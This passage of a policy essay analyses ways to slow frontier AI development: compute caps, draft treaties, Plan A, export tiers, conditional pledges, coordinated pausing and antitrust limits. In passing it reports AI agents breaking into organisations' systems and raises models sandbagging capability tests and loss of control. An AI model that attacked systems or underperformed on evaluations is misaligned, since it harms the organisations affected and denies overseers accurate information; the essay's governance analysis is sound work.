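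*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that Chinese firms might accept a slowdown in which laboratories gradually lengthen the time between releases and speed up again if someone cheats, and it cites SALT as a precedent. According to the paper, the Soviet Union was slightly behind in delivery systems when the talks began and preferred a freeze that locked in a small American advantage to a race it might lose badly.

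That may describe the overall balance when the talks began in 1969, but not the agreement the two sides signed. By 1972 the Soviet Union was ahead in launchers, and the freeze preserved that lead. The United States led in warheads, but the freeze did not preserve that advantage. SALT I is better evidence for the post's broader claim that a follower will accept limits if it can still catch up another way. France and China's refusal to join the test ban also supports this claim, because the ban would have made their weapons programmes slower and more expensive.

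The record is less encouraging about the leader's support. American politicians accepted a Soviet advantage in launchers for five years, while their own missiles were clearly better, but they immediately demanded equality in the next treaty. Senate opposition to SALT II grew as Soviet warheads multiplied in the late 1970s. Giving a follower room to catch up may therefore persuade it to join an agreement, but may later lead the leader to withdraw its support.

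Chinese developers are also in a weaker position than the Soviet Union was in 1972. They have far less computing power than their American rivals, so a few extra weeks between releases would not bring them close to parity. Both superpowers could count missile silos by satellite, and release dates would be as easy to check. But a rule about releases would not limit what laboratories trained in private, just as SALT I did not limit the warheads on each missile.

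## Caps that are staged, tiered or tightened over time

In past arms agreements, leaders wanted limits that kept them ahead, while followers wanted room to catch up. Negotiators of a compute cap could partly choose between these outcomes, because the cap's starting level and how it changes over time determine how fast followers catch up.

### How the shape of a cap affects the gap

Under one fixed ceiling, followers catch up to the ceiling and then, as methods improve, to the model at which the leader stopped. Freezing each developer at its own level would preserve the gap, as long as everyone's methods improve equally fast. Tiers, which give some countries or companies higher limits than others, can preserve the gap or widen it. A ceiling can also fall as methods improve, which stops followers from gaining on the leader's existing models. Alternatively, it can rise on a schedule so that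 everyone can advance slowly.

For a ceiling that starts below the leader's last training run, the earlier formula for catch-up time needs one change. If the cap shrinks by a factor $f$ each year while methods improve by a factor $E$, the follower draws level after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_{\text{leader}}/C_{\text{cap}})}{\ln(E/f)}\ \text{years}.$$

Suppose again that the leader stopped at $10^{27}$ FLOP, the cap starts at $10^{25}$ and $E$ is 3.

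| Change in the cap each year | Years until the follower draws level |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 2.6 |
| Stays the same | 4.2 |
| Halves | 11.4 |
| Falls to a third | Never |

A cap that halved every year might be a compromise, since followers could still catch up, though not soon. But nobody knows $E$ well enough to promise a date. Under the halving cap, followers would draw level in 11.4 years if methods improved threefold a year, but in 4.2 years if methods improved sixfold.

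The designs also differ in who has a reason to join and in what happens when they end:

| Design | Leaders' reason to join | Followers' reason to join | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed ceiling | Weak unless they fear a catastrophe | Strong | Those with the most chips pull ahead |
| Each frozen at its own level | Strong | Weak, unless they expect to fall further behind | The race resumes from roughly the old positions |
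| Falling ceiling | Fairly strong, but they cannot advance either | Weak | The largest jump in training runs |
| Rising ceiling | Moderate | Moderate | A smaller jump |
| Tiers | Strong for the top tier | Weak without compensation | Lower tiers buy the chips they were denied |

### A cap that rises on a schedule

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero prefers rising caps to pauses. Calero argues that time is most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study models close to the ones they fear. A six-month pause that ends before then only postpones that period, and may shorten it if progress is unusually fast afterwards, whereas a cap that rises slowly throughout the period lengthens it.

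Suppose such a cap starts at the size of the leaders' largest run and doubles each year. A follower whose largest run is a tenth of that size, and grows fivefold a year, reaches the cap in about 2.5 years, compared with 1.4 years if the cap were fixed. The leaders keep their advantage for longer and can keep improving their models, which should make the rising cap easier for them to accept.

Calero would also limit each company's total research compute, because final training runs use only about a tenth of it and most algorithmic progress comes from the rest. A progressive tax would apply below the limit, and a cap on single training runs would serve as a backup. Calero acknowledges that per-company limits would bind only the leaders, so more followers would catch up with them. Companies could also evade the limits by splitting into several firms.

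### A cap that falls as methods improve

To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower a cap as fast as methods improve. If training efficiency grows threefold a year, a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP has to fall after three years to

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The right figure would be $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ if $E$ were 2, and $10^{22}$ if $E$ were 10. A regulator that assumed $E$ was 3 when it was actually 6 would allow the effective size of training runs to double every year.

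A leader allowed to keep using its existing models would stay ahead of everyone under the cap, though it could never train a better model. The rule would hurt developers whose methods improved more slowly than the regulator assumed, because the best model they could train would get worse each year. It would also reach smaller developers over time. A training run the size of DeepSeek's R1, an estimated $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would be legal when the cap took effect and illegal ten months later.

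Tightening a cap makes it harder to enforce because a forbidden run then takes less compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP. The same chips would need 20 years to reach the original cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but only nine months to reach the cap in force three years later. Inspectors could safely ignore a cluster of that size at first, but would need to monitor it as the cap fell.

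The smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch generally shrinks as fast as the cap does. If they start with clusters of 16 H100s and $E = 3$, they have to watch single chips within three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They conclude that an agreement must slow improvement in methods as well as limit compute.

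### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe. Their draft agreement would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring of those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. It would also limit further training of existing models to $10^{23}$ FLOP. Companies could keep running their existing models, including the 50 to 100 that, as of mid-2025, were trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and the parties would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence.

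The head of a technical body could lower the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The vetoes would protect each country from a sudden rule aimed at it, but would also let a country block a cut that the others thought necessary, for example because a new method was helping that country's developers catch up under the old limit.

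Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they think this is worth accepting to avoid a race. The US would not lose all of its lead at once. If a leader had a model trained on $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times the cap, followers would need 6.3 years to catch up at $E = 3$, and longer if the research ban worked. But the US could no longer extend its lead, and inspections might reveal some of its methods.

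If neither government fears superintelligence, China has more to gain than the US, because it would get an equal say and would no longer risk falling further behind. If both fear it, the loss of the US lead matters less. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025. They also think an agreement between the two would last only a couple of years without global enforcement, because other countries would catch up. They suggest offering those countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure if they join, and imposing sanctions on any that refuse.

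An appendix describes a gradual route to the agreement. The US and China would first issue joint declarations and track chips, then notify each other of large training runs, then test ways to verify how chips are used. The cap would take effect only after these steps. This sequence builds trust before either side gives up much, but in the meantime it does nothing to stop followers from catching up or leaders from racing ahead.

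### Minimum shares of compute and older research models

A rule can also limit the share of compute that a company uses to make its models more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring American companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves 5 percent for capabilities research. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the 25 percent to improve its models would be helping its competitors at its own expense.

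The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise once auditors had worked out what to exempt from publication. The government would also measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and tighten the shares if progress was too fast. Companies might make their models underperform on these tests to avoid tighter rules, but the AI Futures Project expects auditors to be able to detect this.

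Because the limits are percentages, they would leave the compute ratios between companies under the rule unchanged, but developers outside it would gain on those companies. In Parrack's comparison, a leading American laboratory has 3.5 units of compute and its Chinese counterpart has one. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the American laboratory would in effect use 10 percent of its compute, or 0.35 units. A Chinese laboratory that put half of its compute into capabilities research would use 0.5 units, and it could also read the published work. If the rule bound both laboratories, the American advantage would stay at 3.5 to one.

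As an alternative to the 70 percent rule, the same proposal would let only models that finished training at least nine months earlier do or assist AI research. This limit rises automatically as models age. It would slow progress most when AI was speeding up its own development, so people who doubt that this will happen have little reason to oppose it. A leader bound by such a rule could be at a disadvantage to a follower that was not. If the follower's newest model matched the leader's newest from three months earlier, the follower would be doing research with AI six months ahead of what the leader was allowed to use.

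In the longer term, the AI Futures Project would prefer to cap risk directly, for example at an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month. Developers that made their models safer could then advance faster, so a careful developer might overtake a less careful leader. Calero similarly suggests a higher research limit for companies with an approved safety case. Such rules reward leaders for safety, but they depend on assessors' judgement, and a government could misuse them to punish a company it disliked.

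### A cap set by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 borrows the idea of breakout time from the Iran nuclear agreement. It would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-resourced team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, including fully autonomous recursive self-improvement and the ability to carry out biological attacks. The wide margin is meant to ensure at least a year's warning even if the estimate is badly wrong.

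The cap has to be well below the dangerous level because AI helps to build its successors. A team that is 80 percent of the way there can probably cover the last fifth faster than it covered the one before. Breakout time also depends on chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes $10^{27}$ FLOP to train, and a country that breaks the agreement seizes 100,000 H100s and runs them at half their rated speed of $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. Training takes

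$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^5 \times 0.5 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 2.0 \times 10^7\ \text{seconds},$$

or about eight months. After a year of threefold progress in methods, it would take less than three. To keep the breakout time at eight months, the parties would have to reduce the number of chips within any country's reach by two thirds every year, or permit only weaker models.

The proposal favours deleting the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. It assumes that fully autonomous self-improvement is one to two years away and that open-weight models are six to eight months behind the frontier. Deletion cannot reduce the capabilities available worldwide below those of the best open-weight model. On those assumptions, deleting every model better than that would increase the breakout time to 1.5 to 2.7 years, so reaching the target would probably also require limits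 on chips.

Deletion is the worst of these measures for a leader. It would immediately destroy the leader's advantage in existing models, while followers that had published their weights would lose nothing. The leader would still know how to rebuild its models, so other countries might demand tighter limits on its chips than on theirs. Followers would have good reason to accept such a deal, but a leader would accept one only if it thought its latest models brought the world too close to disaster.

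### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, would deliberately let followers catch up. It recommends a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries declare their compute and the whole world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms.

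Several companies in several countries then reach similar levels of capability. Some of a leader's know-how, such as large collections of training tasks or methods designed around particular chips, would still spread slowly. Governments try to make most further progress come from larger training runs, because they can control chips more easily than ideas. According to Rodriguez and Cox, development in the scenario pauses again in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts, and countries limit growth through tradable compute quotas.

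Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which the US and China would move their chips to licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. The US could then be confident that it had accounted for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would be harmless at first. But if methods improved threefold a year, after three years those chips could do what about 40 percent of China's stock could have done at the start.

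Plan A therefore depends on slowing improvement in methods, and commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether the plan would do that. One argued that publishing research would speed up discovery, since the free exchange of ideas produced most past advances. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make a breakthrough on a small, hidden cluster unlikely. A third preferred a variant that lets research continue but severely restricts the supply of chips, and suggested that this restriction alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

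Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would reject Plan A because it offers China access to American algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Better verification cannot solve this problem, because checking whether countries keep their promises doesn't give them a reason to make any.

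In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee favours publishing all research but expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, because full publication would require the US to give up much of its lead over China.

Friedman's objection is convincing about the governments of 2026, given how officials in both countries have talked about a slowdown. It doesn't rule out an acceptable deal, because Plan A assumes that leaders will come to fear a catastrophe more than losing their lead. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

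Friedman reports that individual members of the AI Futures Project, who support Plan A, give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Their analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48 percent, or about 6 percent a year. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains how to make compute visible but has no procedures for making decisions. Without them, the two countries could agree to a moving cap and then deadlock over when to move it.

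### Tiers in the AI Diffusion Framework

The US government tried to use tiers to keep other countries behind. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited exports of advanced chips and of the weights of closed frontier models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes three tiers: eighteen countries could buy chips freely, China and other countries under an American arms embargo faced an effective ban, and all other countries faced caps and conditions. Large American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the US.

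Middle-tier buyers without special authorisation shared a cap of 50,000 chips per country, which an agreement with Washington could double, according to Digital Policy Alert. A country that ran 50,000 H100s at half speed for 100 days could complete a training run of about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than five times the size of Llama 3.1's. The cap would therefore not have kept a determined country away from the frontier of early 2025. But the leaders' largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, so a country held to a fixed cap would soon have fallen far behind.

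Countries in the middle tier had no say in the design and got little in return. Rhodium Group infers that Washington wanted to tie them to American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. That strategy works only while the alternative is poor. A week after the framework appeared, DeepSeek published R1's weights for anyone to use.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The framework was not enforced, but it was not formally repealed either, and in May 2026 the law firm Pillsbury was still advising exporters that it remained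 legally in effect. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the Commerce Department has now formally repealed it.

A smaller set of tiers has replaced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November exporters have needed licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt. The new rule also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

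The US never enforced the original framework, so the framework offers no evidence on whether tiers can preserve a lead. It does suggest that tiers are politically fragile. A leading country can impose export tiers without anyone's consent, but its own companies lose sales and its partners resent their rank, so its next government may drop the tiers.

### Compute left over when a cap ends

If companies keep buying chips while a cap is in force, they will have enough for training runs much larger than the cap allows. Suppose the leader's chips could support a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP at the start and one five times larger each year. After three years, they could support a run of $1.25 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Lifting the cap then would let the leader's largest run grow about 1,600-fold if the cap had started at $10^{25}$ FLOP and doubled every year, 12,500-fold if it had stayed constant, and about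 340,000-fold if it had fallen to a third of its previous level each year. These figures leave out better methods, but they also assume that companies go on buying chips they cannot use for training. Calero expects a long slowdown to reduce demand for chips, which would make the jump smaller.

A rule that sets minimum shares of compute leaves a similar reserve. A company that had kept 5 percent of its compute for capabilities research could raise that to 50 percent as soon as the rule ended, a tenfold increase without buying more chips. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and worries more about it in international agreements, which could last for years, than in domestic rules that might last about a year.

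When a cap ends, the developers with the most chips would pull ahead again, as they would after a pause. This should reassure a leader considering a temporary cap, but it makes parity less valuable to the follower. As the reserve of chips grows, the leader has more incentive to break the agreement. Calero adds that enforcement also gets harder, because more countries and companies could carry out a forbidden training run.

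The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a country that wanted to leave to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. They concede that such terms are hard to enforce, and give North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. A country that was leaving in order to race would have a strong reason to keep its chips.

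Plan A would instead let each side destroy chips that the other had added since the deal, using remote switches or by placing data centres where the rival could reach them. Friedman mentions Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and warns that governments would be tempted to seize or destroy such exposed sites during a false alarm. The losses would also be unequal. If the US had added nine times as many chips as China, it would lose nine times as much computing power when the deal collapsed. That would make China's parity more durable, but it would remove the reserve that might have made Washington willing to accept parity.

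## Commitments that bind only if others join

A developer that refuses to stop first may still pledge to stop if enough rivals do too. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes this rule for AI laboratories. An outsider's power to stop a training run would take effect only when a set number of laboratories had signed.

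A pledge of this kind has four steps:

1. Each developer signs a promise to halt training above an agreed level.
2. The promise names a threshold, such as three of the four leading developers, and a deadline.
3. If enough developers sign in time, the halt begins for all signers at once.
4. If too few sign, nobody has to do anything.

### Four developers and a threshold of three

Suppose four developers are each deciding whether to pause. Each pause makes all four safer, which adds 1 to every developer's payoff, but the developer that pauses loses 2 in competitive position. If all four race, each gets 0. The table shows one developer's payoff.

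| Others that pause or sign | No contract: pause | No contract: continue | Contract: sign | Contract: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Without a contract, a developer always gets 1 more by continuing than by pausing, so everyone races. With a contract, a developer that signs never does worse than it would in a race, so it no longer has to fear stopping alone. If exactly two others have signed, its signature starts the pause and it gets 1 instead of 0. But if all three others have signed, the pause will happen anyway, and it gets 3 by not signing and only 2 by signing.

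Confidence in the others can therefore backfire. If a developer thinks each of the others will sign with probability $q$, signing is the better bet when

$$3q^2(1-q) > q^3,$$

or when $q$ is below 75 percent. Above that, it does better to let the others carry the cost.

Raising the threshold to four removes the gain from staying outside, since any refusal would stop the pause for everyone, but it also gives every developer a veto. The right threshold depends partly on how long the pause is meant to last. In a forum post, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) argues that a slowdown of about a month would not risk the American lead over China, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could start without anyone else. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests starting with domestic regulation and expanding it into an international agreement later.

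If a fifth developer publishes its weights, never signs, and makes enough progress to halve the safety that each pause provides, three signers get $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$ each, so a pledge with a threshold of three is no longer worth signing. Four signers would only break even. The pledge could release its signers when an outsider came too close, as the escalator clause did in the naval treaties, but an outsider might soon be that close. According to a reply to Abu Baker's post, Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind the frontier on Epoch's index.

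### Paying the signers when a pledge fails

In the example, nobody signing is also a stable outcome, because a single signature changes nothing. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises to pay those who sign a bonus if too few sign.

If the bonus is 0.1 and all four developers must sign, each does better by signing, whatever the others do. A developer that signs gets 0.1 instead of nothing if anyone else refuses, and 2 instead of nothing if all the others sign. All four therefore sign, the pledge succeeds, and the sponsor pays nobody. With a threshold of three, the bonus still rules out the outcome in which nobody signs, but the fourth developer gains by staying out, as before.

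For real companies, the bonus for signing would have to outweigh the resulting legal costs and loss of secrecy. The sponsor would also need to set a threshold that could plausibly be met. If everyone knows that one of four developers will refuse, the other three can sign a pledge that binds only if all four join, just to collect the money.

Laboratory experiments suggest that the gain from staying outside is the harder problem. In 1986 the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues asked members of small groups whether they would give up a few dollars. If enough of them did, everyone in the group would get a larger sum. Refunding contributions when a group fell short did little to increase giving, while requiring everyone to pay once a group had succeeded increased it much more. Later crowdfunding experiments by Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found that refund bonuses could raise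 the success rate by half or more. People risking small sums are an imperfect guide to companies risking billions, but the 1986 result is what one would expect from the payoffs.

### Thresholds in treaties

Many treaties work like assurance contracts, because they bind nobody until enough countries have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including rich ones that had produced 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36 percent, rejected the treaty in 2001. This gave Russia, which had produced 17 percent, a veto, because the remaining rich countries accounted for only 47 percent. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February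 2005. The United States, the largest rich emitter, stayed outside, as the fourth developer does in the example.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only after all 44 states it lists, each of which had nuclear reactors, have ratified it. The United States and China signed but never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The treaty is still not in force, although most nuclear powers stopped explosive tests in the 1990s and kept to that for decades.

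The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did better. To take effect, it needed 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the harmful chemicals to join, and this happened within a year and a half. It also restricted members' trade in those chemicals with non-members. This penalized countries for staying out, which neither the Kyoto threshold nor the test ban did.

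An AI agreement could take effect once its participants hold a set share of computing power, rather than once a set number have signed. If the US has nine times as much computing power as China, a threshold of 80 percent of their combined total would let the agreement take effect with American developers alone, while a threshold of 95 percent would give each country a veto.

### Coordinated pausing

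A dangerous discovery can also start a pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed such a scheme in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders working for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and do the same.
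4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Everyone resumes only after reaching a safety threshold.

They described four versions. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) examined each under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

| Version | What makes other developers pause | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
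|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | The developers together | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Notice from an auditor they all use | The auditor | Real, but with a better defence |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | None |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor was the most promising option until governments could pass a law. They noted that a developer might dishonestly trigger a pause, either to catch up if it was behind or to hold back its rivals if it was ahead. A contract might also fail to stop a developer that would rather pay the penalty, so they suggested tying penalties to revenue and having cloud providers cut off computing power during a pause.

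They considered the fear of Chinese catch-up overblown for three reasons. Pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. The last reason has not held up, since several Chinese companies now compete to build such models. Export controls still matter. Whether a pause would be short depends on how quickly the developer could make the dangerous model safe, and nobody can promise in advance that this will be quick.

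Open-weight developers fit badly into any version of the scheme. It requires developers to restrict access to models similar to the one that failed, which is impossible once the weights are public. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that with an open model, there is no company in which to place an outside supervisor.

Companies have adopted parts of the first two steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their "if-then commitments", under which a company takes set actions when its own model reaches a certain capability. But their promises to stop are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they would halt development until their controls were adequate. The top four scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less.

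The third step has no binding equivalent. The closest example came in July 2026, when Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. One company's disclosure led another to investigate, but no agreement obliged either to pause. Leading laboratories have also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which could be the start of a mutual auditor, but as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could see, none had named an outsider who could stop anything.

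### Clauses that work in reverse

Some companies' safety policies let them relax their own restraint when rivals make progress. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its controls fell short. It revised the policy in February 2026 and, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

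If a significant lead means three months, a company five months ahead would have to delay for only about two months before a rival at full speed got close enough to free it from the commitment. A company two months ahead would not have to delay at all. If several companies had the same clause and were all within three months of each other, none would have to stop, however dangerous it thought its own models were. Leading American companies are usually about that close. The clause leaves companies free to delay when it doesn't require them to, as Anthropic did with its pretraining in November.

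OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had really changed, say so publicly and judge that its own change would not add meaningfully to the danger. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta's framework commits the company to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Once any developer has published the weights of a model with the same dangerous ability, no later model is unique, so a single careless release could permanently end the commitment.

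The case for such clauses is reasonable when the danger is misuse, because withholding a model protects few people if attackers can already download a similarly capable one. The case is much weaker when the danger is loss of control, because each additional misaligned model could cause its own catastrophe.

OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Felstead objects that the charter never defines which projects qualify or how close is close enough, so OpenAI could always decide that no project had met the condition.

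### Threatening a rival's supply

The pledges so far rely on the follower wanting to join. In October 2026 Salib and Simon Goldstein instead proposed threatening to restrict trade with China unless it agrees to a mutual slowdown. They had already argued for working with China in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), and the threat is a new way to pursue that cooperation.

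The logic is easy to put in numbers. Suppose racing is worth 30 to Beijing and a mutual slowdown 25, and that throttling would cost it 12. Beijing should accept the deal if

$$25 - 12s > 30 - 12p,$$

where $p$ is the chance that Washington throttles trade after a refusal and $s$ the chance that it does so even after a deal. The difference between $p$ and $s$ must exceed 42 percentage points. A threat that Beijing thinks 60 percent likely would be enough if it fully trusted Washington to keep a deal, but not if it saw a 30 percent chance of restrictions anyway.

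That trust is hard to create. The United States imposed its chip controls without offering to lift them in return for a slowdown, and it withdrew from the Iran deal while Iran was complying. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that governments historically did not use export controls as bargaining chips. They did, however, adjust controls when an adversary's behaviour changed, and slowing dangerous AI development could count as such a change.

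China can also retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earth supply and has restricted exports. It adds that several large American chipmakers earned more in China than at home, and that supply chains rerouted around earlier tariffs. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, argues that the rare earth controls frightened Washington into a technology détente. If so, Beijing has already made Washington back down once, and it might doubt that an American threat was serious.

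Washington still has some leverage. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, writes that China's own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, are not ready for production, and that American and allied companies still service tools in China. Existing rules would allow the US to stop that servicing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* holds that fear of falling further behind is the main driver of Beijing's AI priorities, so a threat to widen the gap would at least concern something Beijing cares about. But the same fear could convince Beijing to race harder before the supplies stop. Such restrictions look more useful for bringing a hesitant government into a deal that offers it real benefits than for forcing a deal on a government determined to refuse.

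### Seeing a violation in time

Any trigger needs an event that all sides can observe and agree on, and pacing does not yet have one. In November, Leicht wrote of pacing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means" or how to put it into operation. Developers can train their models to pass capability tests, and a follower with better methods could stay below a compute threshold. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a fixed rule only moves human judgement into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger.

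The signal must also come early enough. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Recognising a problem inside a rival company could take even longer.

Suppose the leader pauses while a follower three months behind secretly keeps training at full speed. If the leader notices after two months and needs another three to train a new model, the follower will be two months ahead by then. If the leader notices after two weeks, the follower will be only about two weeks ahead. And if the follower moves at half speed because it has no new American models to copy, the leader can take the full five months and still be slightly ahead. By 2025, the Iran deal's snapback of sanctions was too slow in the same way.

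### Antitrust law

American companies face a legal obstacle to any joint pledge. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and courts usually condemn agreements to restrict output without weighing their benefits. Felstead thinks there is a considerable risk that courts would treat a direct agreement to pause this way. A company that pauses entirely on its own is fairly safe, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. The conditional pause that companies might accept is therefore legally riskier than the unilateral pause they are afraid to make.

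A mutual auditor that applied objective tests would help somewhat, because the companies could then argue that a court should weigh the benefits of their arrangement against the harm to competition. An existing statute on research ventures guarantees that approach and can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. But the statute excludes restrictions on output, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

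Until December 2024, federal antitrust guidelines protected research collaborations that left at least three independent rivals. Even those guidelines would not have covered a pause by three of the four leading developers, which would have left only one. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that in February the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began asking for views on new guidance.

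Felstead (2026) returned to the question in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* after Anthropic raised the possibility in June of a coordinated, verified pause. By September, a lawsuit had made the question a practical one. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that the suit accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Private plaintiffs can bring such cases regardless of government policy.

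The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. This administration seems unlikely to grant it, judging by Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted their sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute implies. That seems right for shared tests and incident reports, and the laboratories already exchange information about distillation, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported. It is much less clear that existing law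 would allow an agreement to stop training.

A statute would avoid the problem, because a company that pauses on the government's orders does not break antitrust law. Congress could also make the statute conditional, for example by having a cap on American developers take effect only when China adopts a matching one.

### A rule for resuming

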